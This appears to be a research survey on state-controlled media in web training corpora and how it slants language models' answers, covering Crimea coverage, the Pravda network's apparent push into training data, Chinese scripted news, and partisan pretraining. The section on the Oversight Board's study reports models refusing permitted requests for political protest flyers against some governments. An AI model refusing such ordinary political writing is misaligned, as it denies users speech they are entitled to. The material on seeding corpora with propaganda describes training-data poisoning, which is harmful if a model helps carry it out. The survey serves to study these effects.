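The word "controlled" also doesn't identify which government's views a page carries. Radio Free Asia, an American-funded network with a Uyghur service, is in the same category as Xinhua. If the Uyghur pages include its reports, some of the pages counted as controlled could be critical of the Chinese government. American outlets supplied only 208,000 of the 39 million pages in languages other than English, but even a few thousand would matter in a language with 30,000 state media pages.

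### Crimea in Russian and Ukrainian coverage

Li and colleagues compared 269,001 articles from state-controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets. They used language models to extract factual statements from each article, discard opinion and editorial comment, and rewrite each statement so that it made sense on its own. They then grouped the statements by topic. The statements quoted below are therefore the models' versions of what the outlets published.

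Differences in framing survived this process. A statement from Russian outlets reads "The Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia in March", and one from Ukrainian outlets reads "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula in early 2014". In November 2018, Russian forces seized two Ukrainian gunboats and a tugboat near the Kerch Strait, which separates Crimea from Russia. Both sides report the seizure, but the Russian statement starts by saying that the vessels "illegally traversed the Russian maritime border", and the Ukrainian one by saying that Russian ships "fired on and seized" them.

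Differences in selection are easiest to see in the Russian- and Ukrainian-language articles, because the two sides contributed almost equal numbers of statements (432,329 and 428,557). Six topics concerned Crimea. Russian outlets supplied 96.0% of the statements about the bridge Russia built across the strait and 64.6% of those about the 2014 referendum on joining Russia. Ukrainian outlets supplied 68.1% of the statements about the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body, which Russia has banned, and 64.7% of those about the closure of a canal that had carried water to Crimea. Statements about the 2018 incident were split almost evenly.

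Russian and Ukrainian outlets chose different facts even when they covered the same topic. Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the statements with their country of origin hidden. The comparison showed that, on the topic of the bridge, Russian outlets reported construction milestones and economic benefits, while Ukrainian outlets reported damage to archaeological sites and shipping.

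The English-language articles are much less balanced, with 215,984 from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements on most of the ten Crimea topics. Ukrainian outlets supplied 17.6% of those on the 2018 incident and 21.2% of those on the Mejlis, about ten times their share of the articles. These figures describe only part of what an English-language model learns about Crimea, because private newspapers and independent broadcasters also cover it.

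### From the archive to a model

A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, so finding state media in the archive does not establish that models were trained on it. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched the archive for 326 domains that follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found content from 325. The archive therefore does not exclude such sites, but this result does not show how much text they supply. Li and colleagues, using a different list of outlets, counted 2.35 million English pages from Chinese state media.

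Ahmed and colleagues then looked for signs of censored training text in the answers of seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Their questions covered 1,147 politically or otherwise sensitive subjects, such as dissidents and censored keywords, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They asked each question in simplified characters, used in mainland China, and in traditional characters, used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. To determine whether each answer more closely resembled Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, or Chinese Wikipedia, they used a classifier trained on both. In a separate check, the classifier correctly classified 91% of articles from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

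For four of the seven models, answers in simplified characters resembled censored text significantly more often than answers in traditional characters did. Every model showed a difference on at least one of the study's four measures, which also covered refusals and how opinionated the answers were. The ordinary nouns help rule out general differences between the two scripts as the cause, but people in Taiwan and the mainland might write differently about politics even without censorship. The researchers also had no access to most of the models' training data.

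Some websites may exist mainly to get into training data. The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Kremlin sites, publishes millions of articles a year, and several research groups suspect that these are meant mainly for language models. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

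Even after this thousandfold increase, the number of Pravda articles is very small. A monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single crawl, they would make up one page in 50,000. FineWeb contains about 200 times as many English pages from Russian state outlets, counting repeated copies. DFRLab expects the Pravda articles to skew answers on subjects important to Russian foreign policy, especially where other text is scarce, but has not shown that they do.

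The lab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, before post-training, had memorised older propaganda. Researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it completed the rest. It reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times that year. The researchers could not get the model to reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian influence operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Most of the Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, so the lab could not test them.

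Web design can also keep text out of the archive. Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript, the code that many sites use to load their articles. When DFRLab checked pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that redistribute state media, it found pages with no article text. Press releases on the same sites did not depend on JavaScript, and Llama reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word.

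### TildeOpen's filters for Russian text

A few developers have tried to remove state propaganda before training. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how they filtered the data in two steps for a model from the Latvian company Tilde that covers 34 European languages.

The first filtering step removed whole websites in every language. The blocklists included the Pravda network, outlets under European Union sanctions and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. Since March 2022, the EU has banned the broadcast and distribution of content from several Russian state outlets, and Bergmanis and colleagues treat compliance with the ban as a legal obligation.

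The second step was their own choice and applied only to Russian. They still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining text, so they sorted it into 200 clusters with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together. For example, "front", "army" and "missile" might define one cluster. They then deleted the clusters whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. In total, content filtering removed about 5% of the Russian documents and left 77.5 billion tokens.

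Bergmanis and colleagues base their justification on Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia have faced up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and a law of December 2022 extended the ban on what the state calls LGBT propaganda. They argue that Russian web text on these subjects mostly reflects one state-approved view because the law suppresses the alternatives. They say writers in the other languages can express a range of views.

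The argument is strongest for text published inside Russia since 2022. But web corpora also contain much older pages, and people also write in Russian in Ukraine, the Baltic states and exile. The topic filter does not distinguish between these sources, so it could remove a war diary from Kharkiv, a 2012 support forum for gay teenagers, or reporting by the independent outlets that supply 4.2% of Russian-language state media pages in Li and colleagues' data. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums.

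The contrast between Russian and other languages is also less clear than they suggest. TildeOpen covers Turkish and Hungarian, in which state media makes up 3.4% and 3.1% of FineWeb2 pages, compared with 1.0% in Russian. State-controlled outlets supply more than 90% of those pages in both languages, but website blocklists were the only filter applied to them. Turkish and Hungarian state media can slant a corpus even without censorship laws like Russia's.

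In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 pages in nine languages that search engines had returned for queries about twenty pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe. Trained readers judged that 388 of the pages supported the narrative in question. A combined blocklist of known propaganda sites caught only 35% of these 388 pages, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative.

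Of the 251 supporting pages that the blocklist missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* that described sanctions as a "boomerang" for Europe. Tonneau and colleagues used different blocklists from Tilde's, and theirs worked better in Russian (an F1 score of 0.64) than overall (0.39).

A topic filter has the opposite problem because it removes neutral and critical pages along with propaganda. Deleting all 248 Russian-language pages in the study would have removed the 36% that supported the narrative, along with neutral reports, articles giving both sides, attempts to debunk the claim and unrelated pages. The proportion of supportive pages in Tilde's deleted clusters could be quite different, since its documents did not come from searches for propaganda.

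Judging each page separately is more accurate but still unreliable. The best model in the study, GPT-5.4, found 69% of the pages that supported a narrative, and 27% of the pages it flagged were false alarms. Smaller models often mistook discussion of a narrative for support. People had trouble with the same distinction, and a third reader had to settle 16% of the cases that two readers had judged.

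Nobody has measured whether Tilde's filter changed TildeOpen's answers. Bergmanis and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the filter, because of the cost, and did not test TildeOpen for political bias. They argue that most existing bias tests are in English and reflect American concerns, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. It would be cheaper to train two small models on the same Russian text, one with the deleted clusters and one without, and compare their answers about Crimea or gay rights.

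## Chinese state-coordinated news and what chatbots say in Chinese

Chinese newspapers, both party-run and commercial, print many articles that the central government has scripted, and the wording then spreads to websites that would not be on a list of state outlets. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this material from web corpora to the answers of commercial chatbots.

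They argue that official text is common on the Chinese web, that developers train on it, and that it makes chatbots' answers more favourable to the Chinese government, especially in Chinese. Six studies support different parts of this argument. The researchers accept that each result alone could have a more benign explanation, but think that state control of the media best explains all six together. In their summary in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they add that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence chatbots in the past.

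### Official wording on the Chinese web

Waight and colleagues assembled two collections of "state-coordinated media", their term for news that the state scripted or selected. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier project had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and offers approved content. They compared both with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl.

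To detect copied passages, they listed the sequences of five consecutive words in each document and calculated how similar the lists were. If no sequence repeats within a document, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in document A × sequences in document B).

Waight and colleagues counted a web page and an article as a match if their similarity was 0.2 or more. For example, a page with 2,000 sequences and an article with 500 have a similarity of 200 / √(2,000 × 500) = 0.2 if they share 200 sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

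About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese corpus, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that state outlets' own sites made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb2. The two corpora differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but official text clearly appears on many sites besides those of the outlets that first publish it.

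A match usually means that two documents share passages, not that one reprints the other. Many of the web pages combined several pieces of content with no single subject, and official phrases recur in texts about unrelated events. The 1.64% therefore measures how far official wording has spread, and the share of complete scripted articles must be lower.

Waight and colleagues also report finding 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison counts official text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, they found it in 0.13% of documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

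These counts show that an open corpus contains state-coordinated text, but not whether a company kept such text when it filtered its own training data or whether the text affects a model's answers.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised official text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese pages in CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

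A phrase counted as memorised if the normalised edit distance was below 0.4. This distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. For a 20-character ending, the limit was therefore seven changes, which give a distance of 0.35.

GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. None completed a larger share of the ordinary phrases. One model completed word for word a string of party slogans that includes "strengthen the Four Confidences, and achieve the Two Upholds".

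A model might complete a formulaic slogan without having seen it, so Waight and colleagues measured how predictable the phrases were. They searched a sample of CulturaX for every ending that followed each ten-word opening. Only one ending appeared for 44% of the ordinary openings, compared with 6.5% of the official ones. The official phrases were therefore less predictable, so memorisation is the better explanation.

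The completion rates make it likely that these commercial models were trained on official text. They do not measure how much state media the models have memorised, because the researchers chose repeated and distinctive phrases. They also do not identify the source, since a model could have learned a slogan from a party newspaper, a company website or a foreign article quoting it.

### Further training on scripted news

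To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2, using the version with 13 billion parameters. Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. The researchers trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted newspaper articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
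- general web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after removing pages that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

Each copy received 64,000 training examples of at most 512 tokens. The researchers saved a version after every 6,400 examples and gave all versions the same English instruction training. GPT-4o then compared the versions' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

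After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on unscripted news or general web text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The answers to "Is China an autocracy?", asked in Chinese, show the differences.

| Further training | Answer after 64,000 examples, in summary |
|---|---|
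| None | China is autocratic, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | China is not autocratic and has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | China is a democratic country with a socialist form of democracy |

Not every answer follows this order. When asked whether China's local elections are fair, the model trained on general web text answered yes and wrongly described a multi-party system, while the model trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules. The comparisons across all 144 questions are therefore better evidence than any single answer, although they measure how often answers became more favourable, not by how much.

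This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because the models differed only in the text used for further training. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is slightly less well controlled. The researchers matched articles on topics as broad as business and finance, so the two sets could still cover different subjects.

The experiment cannot show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Text used late in training tends to have more influence, and Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news after all its original pretraining. Commercial developers also use much more Chinese text and more extensive post-training. When Waight and colleagues translated the instruction training into Chinese, the effect became smaller. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 led to the same conclusions.

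The effect of scripted news also depended on the language of the question. It was strongest in simplified Chinese, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and weaker in languages that share fewer. Waight and colleagues therefore predicted that commercial models trained on similar text would give answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English.

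### The same questions in Chinese and English

They first tested this prediction with GPT-3.5 in a preregistered experiment. They asked it questions in both languages, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question.

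For 70 questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese version as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. However, they leaned strongly toward the Chinese answer on some of these 191 questions and toward the English one on others.

In a larger test, Waight and colleagues used 828 questions about six countries and had language models judge the answers. For questions about China, the judges rated the answer more favourable when the question was asked in Chinese in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The percentage was higher for the larger model from each company. Several models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese, but those about the United States and Britain showed no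 clear pattern.

GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge's preference for its own family would not lead it to favour the answer to the Chinese question. But a judge could share the tested model's slant and misjudge what counts as favourable. To check for such errors, Waight and colleagues had three research assistants label a sample and used their majority votes to correct the estimates, which changed little. In their later study of 37 countries, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also gave similar results when judging the same Claude answers.

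The researchers' own questions might not resemble what people ask, so they repeated the test with real users' questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four commercial models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

In a separate sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, about half of the users wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and about 30% wanted information or an opinion. This slant could therefore reach people who read what ChatGPT wrote but never used it themselves.

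These comparisons show that the language gap appears in commercial models and in realistic use, but they do not identify its cause. Developers may, for example, do more post-training in English, so that a model gives careful, balanced answers about politics in English but follows its pretraining text more closely in Chinese.

### General sentiment in Chinese text

People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without instructions from the state. The Llama experiment partly supports this explanation, since general Chinese web text also made answers more favourable. But scripted news had a larger effect than general web text or unscripted news, so general sentiment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

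The web text in that experiment came from CulturaX, which contains pages from a heavily censored internet. The researchers removed only the pages that overlapped with the official articles they had collected, so the remaining text is not a sample of free opinion. The experiment can separate the effect of scripted news from that of other Chinese text, but not the effect of patriotism from that of censorship. Ahmed and colleagues' comparison of simplified and traditional characters comes closer to separating those two, because many people who write in traditional characters live outside mainland China's censorship system.

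The answers about Russia and North Korea are also evidence against simple national pride as the explanation. Pride in China would not necessarily make someone more favourable to Kim Jong Un, while official Chinese media might well present both governments sympathetically. Ordinary Chinese writers could have adopted those views from the media, though, which would make general sentiment hard to distinguish from state influence.

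Waight and colleagues also ran a test in which national sentiment should matter less. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in the languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccines. The models gave the American schedule between 65% and 78% of the time. But when a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the local answer if most speakers of the language lived in that country. This supports the idea that public institutions can influence a model's answers in a language through the text they publish, although it is not direct evidence about propaganda.

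### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the language gap, other countries with controlled media should have one too. Waight and colleagues selected 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. In these countries, one government's media policy can affect much of the text in the language. Spanish-speaking countries would not qualify, because Spanish speakers live under many governments.

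They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models answered more favourably in its national language than in English. For the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or less so.

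Several checks support this result. The pattern generally did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not simply reflect a more positive tone in some languages. However, answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries. The main result also held with other measures of media freedom, and with Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when the comparison language was Chinese.

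The pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders, especially for the Claude models. Waight and colleagues suggest that these models avoid judging political figures.

These checks do not establish that the correlation is causal. The freest group consists of Sweden, Estonia, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Lithuania, and the least free group consists of India, Vietnam, Turkey, Tajikistan, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. The two groups also differ in wealth, region and political culture, and the reported checks do not adjust for these. Asking thousands of questions does not solve this, because there are still only 37 countries.

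A more direct test would replace press freedom with the share of text in each language that comes from state-controlled outlets. Li and colleagues have measured this share for many languages. If training data causes the language gap, the share should predict the gap better than press freedom does.

### Repeating the audits on newer models

The published audits used models that were already out of date when the paper appeared, so Waight and colleagues repeated three of the studies with models available in spring 2026 and posted the results on a companion website.

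The site's *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models from five developers judged the answers, which reduces the risk that one model family's slant affects the result.

The researchers also changed how they handled refusals. In the original audit, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so a model that refused more often in English would have appeared to favour China in Chinese. The new audit excludes every question that a model refused in either language. This removes the distortion but also excludes 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, possibly including some of the most sensitive ones.

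The relationship with press freedom also persisted, according to the site's *Cross-National Audit*. Refusals again varied widely, from 2.5% of questions for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The newer models completed more of the official phrases than the older ones, but part of this increase may come from changes in method, which the site's *Memorization Evidence* describes. The newer models were instructed to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring program now looks for the correct ending anywhere in the answer, so a longer answer is more likely to contain a match. These changes make comparisons between old and new models uncertain. They matter less for comparisons within one model, where official phrases still had a higher completion rate than ordinary ones.

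### Prompt language and developer origin

DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers to questions about China were more favourable than its English answers in only 59% of comparisons. The gap was small because the English answers were already strongly favourable, describing China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing languages therefore cannot measure a slant that a model shows in both.

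Answers about China clearly depend on a model's developer as well as the language. The site's *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language and uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the odds that one model's answer will be more favourable to China than another's. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds against an average model were about 40 to 1, which means that it would give the more favourable answer about 98% of the time. In the *Nature* paper, an older DeepSeek model, R1, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions.

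In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared the two influences directly. They selected 60 political issues from 13,374 American and Chinese news articles, half of them related to each country. They combined each issue with 100 realistic writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report, and three ways of framing the issue. Writing each combination in two languages gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

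Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the tested models, classified each answer as supportive, critical, neutral or a refusal, with two degrees of support and criticism. Its F1 score was 0.81 on 500 answers that people had labelled. The table shows the percentage of supportive answers minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from Lim and Röttger's results.

| Model and developer's country | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
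|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | 23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | −14.3 | 28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On China-related issues, switching from English to Chinese made all four models more supportive, by 17 to 43 points. In English, all four were more critical than supportive, and the Chinese models were on average only 9 points more favourable than the American ones. In Chinese, the difference between the two groups was 24 points.

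If models simply wrote more positively in Chinese, support on US-related issues should have risen by a similar amount. But the American models became only 5 to 7 points more supportive on those issues, and the Chinese models became more critical.

However, the scores measure support for an issue rather than for a country. The US-related issues include cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, so a supportive answer is not necessarily pro-American. GPT-4o-mini and Llama both changed their stance on this issue more than on most others, which may explain part of the increase in their scores.

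Lim and Röttger measured the effects of language and the developer's country with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same mix of stances and rises as the mixes become less alike. It averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so language had a slightly larger effect overall. Language mattered most on China-related issues such as Xi's approach to governance, while the developer's country mattered more on many US-related ones, such as American influence in Latin America.

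They caution that their findings on developer origin are only descriptive. American and Chinese companies may use different training text and post-training, and they work under different laws. With two models from each country, national differences are also hard to separate from differences between individual companies.

Other researchers put more emphasis on developers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) had models describe political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and found differences according to the developer's region. Their title, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, suggests that models take on their developers' views, but a regional difference could also arise unintentionally if developers in each region collect more local text.

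### Refusals to criticise governments

A chatbot can also favour a government by refusing to criticise it. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, examined this in its July 2026 study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*. The study covers ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta funds the Board but had no role in the research, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*.

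Researchers in Australia gave the models identical requests about ten countries. Five restrict political criticism by law (China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia), and five are more permissive (the United States, Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Chile). On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 14% about the permissive ones.

The differences were sharpest in requests for protest flyers, which *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes in detail. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for flyers against Xi Jinping and every request about the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. It produced all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request about Xi and the kings of Thailand and Cambodia but produced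 every flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, so legal restrictions do not predict every refusal.

These refusals do not necessarily mean that the models favour authoritarian governments. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the models were more likely to tell users to support governments that permit free speech, and more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. A model that had simply absorbed state propaganda would probably support the restrictive governments. The advice against protest fits better with caution about legal or physical danger to the user, although the researchers made their requests from Australia, where the foreign laws did not apply.

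The Board could not determine the cause, but named biased training data and companies' concern about legal risk as possibilities. DCN, a network of researchers on digital rights, reports that Nicolas Suzor, a Board member, also suggested interactions between safety measures and a lack of care by companies.

### Observations that separate the causes

Training text, post-training and safety rules can each give a chatbot a national slant, and they can act together. The most direct way to separate their effects is to change one while keeping the others the same. Waight and colleagues did this for training text in the Llama experiment, giving every version the same post-training. They found that training text alone can make answers more favourable to China, with a larger effect in Chinese than in English.

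The language gap in commercial models is evidence that developers' own views don't explain all of the models' slant. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to favour the Chinese government only when users write in Chinese, so Chinese training text is a more likely source. Post-training may still affect the size of the gap. In the Llama experiment, instruction training in Chinese weakened the effect of scripted news, so a company that does most of its post-training in English could leave more of the slant in its models' Chinese answers.

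Differences between developers' models in the same language are harder to interpret, because they could come from either the corpora or post-training. Comparing a model before and after post-training would help. If the pretrained version is neutral and the finished assistant favours the developer's country, the slant came from post-training. If both have the same slant, the corpus is the more likely source. Lim and Röttger tested only finished assistants, so their results don't show which is the source.

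The most informative comparison of refusals is between two Google models. Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five requests for flyers against Xi and all five against Cambodia's king, and in nearly every refusal about Cambodia or Thailand its reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy. Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for political material about any country. Neither the developer's nationality nor the language of the requests can explain this difference. Unless Google trained the two models on very different text, the most likely explanation is that their post-training or safety rules differ.

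## Partisan training text and named sources: effects on how models judge texts

Companies also use language models to moderate posts, check claims and select news. In these uses, a slanted model can treat two sides differently without stating a political opinion. Researchers have tested whether a model's judgements change when it is trained on partisan text, or when the text it is judging carries the name of an author or outlet.

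### Partisan training text and hate speech detection

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on partisan training text. The experiment used two models from 2019: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which writes text. Both are very small by current standards.

The researchers continued pretraining copies of each model, each copy on one of six text collections of similar size. Three contained news from American outlets that the website AllSides rates as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The other three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. The researchers first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text, so any effect would come from material that an ordinary toxicity filter lets through.

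Feng and colleagues measured each copy's lean with the political compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to give a social and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). For RoBERTa, they left a gap in the sentence "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "endorse" with those of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". For GPT-2, they generated several responses to each statement and used another model to classify them as agreeing or disagreeing.

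The scores generally moved toward the political leaning of the training text. Left-leaning Reddit posts produced the most striking shift, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng and colleagues suggest that news affected economic scores more than Reddit text did because news often covers the economy, while political discussion on social media focuses more on social issues. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

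The smaller shifts are weak evidence on their own, because compass scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight newer models from Google and Alibaba in 14 languages and many formats. Changing the language often shifted a score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, roughly as much as training on news had shifted RoBERTa's social score. Feng and colleagues, however, used the same questions and procedure for every copy of a model.

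They then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan copies to detect hate speech and misinformation. All five learned from the same labelled examples with the same settings, so the experiment can show that the partisan text caused the differences between them. The table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the two classes, such as hateful and harmless posts.

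| Further training of RoBERTa | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74% | 88.80% |
| Left-leaning news | 88.75% | 88.61% |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 88.78% | 87.84% |
| Right-leaning news | 88.45% | 86.51% |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.34% | 86.01% |

The best and worst copies differ by less than half a percentage point on hate speech and by 2.8 points on misinformation. On misinformation, every partisan copy except the one trained on left-leaning news did significantly worse than the original.

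The hate speech results look less uniform when divided by the group under attack. These are some of the scores.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Muslims | 89.98 | 89.90 | 88.68 | 89.26 |
| Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
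| Men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
| White people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |

An average can hide such differences because gains for one group cancel losses for another. Suppose one filter catches 900 of 1,000 hateful posts attacking one group and 800 of 1,000 attacking another, while a second filter catches 800 and 900. Both catch 85% overall. In Feng and colleagues' data, the copy trained on left-leaning news scored only 0.32 points higher on average across all ten target groups than the copy trained on right-leaning news. But it scored 1.31 points higher on attacks against Latinx people and 1.80 points lower on attacks against Christians.

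Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning copies were better at detecting attacks on minorities, and right-leaning copies were better at detecting attacks on dominant groups such as men and white people. There are exceptions, such as the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts, which scored lowest of all the copies on attacks against men. Most of the gaps are only a point or two, and the paper gives no error bars for the scores by target group.

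When judging misinformation, left-leaning copies were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. Right-leaning copies did the opposite. For example, the right-leaning copies accepted a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime, while the left-leaning copies accepted a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan.

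However, the scores for individual outlets probably rest on very few items. The left-leaning news copy scored 96.30% on *National Review* and 82.35% on the *Washington Times*, which match 26 out of 27 and 14 out of 17. Its scores on the other three right-leaning outlets also match fractions with denominators below 30. If so, one more mistake would lower a score by about four to seven points.

Combining models that make different mistakes can improve accuracy. When Feng and colleagues combined the partisan copies' predictions, balanced accuracy in detecting misinformation rose to 90.88%, higher than that of any single copy or the original model.

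### Later work on larger models

Several later studies changed the prompt instead of the training text. Debevc and colleagues told their eight models to adopt a political persona and then classify 13,320 posts from one of Feng and colleagues' hate speech datasets. The personas had a large effect on the compass test. Google's Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a persona, 6.94 with a free-market one and −7.42 with a Marxist one. But the same kind of instruction had only a modest effect on the average probability that a model assigned to "hate".

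The group under attack and the size of the model mattered more for detection. Without a persona, the average AUC was 0.57 for attacks on women and 0.69 for attacks on LGBTQ+ people. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

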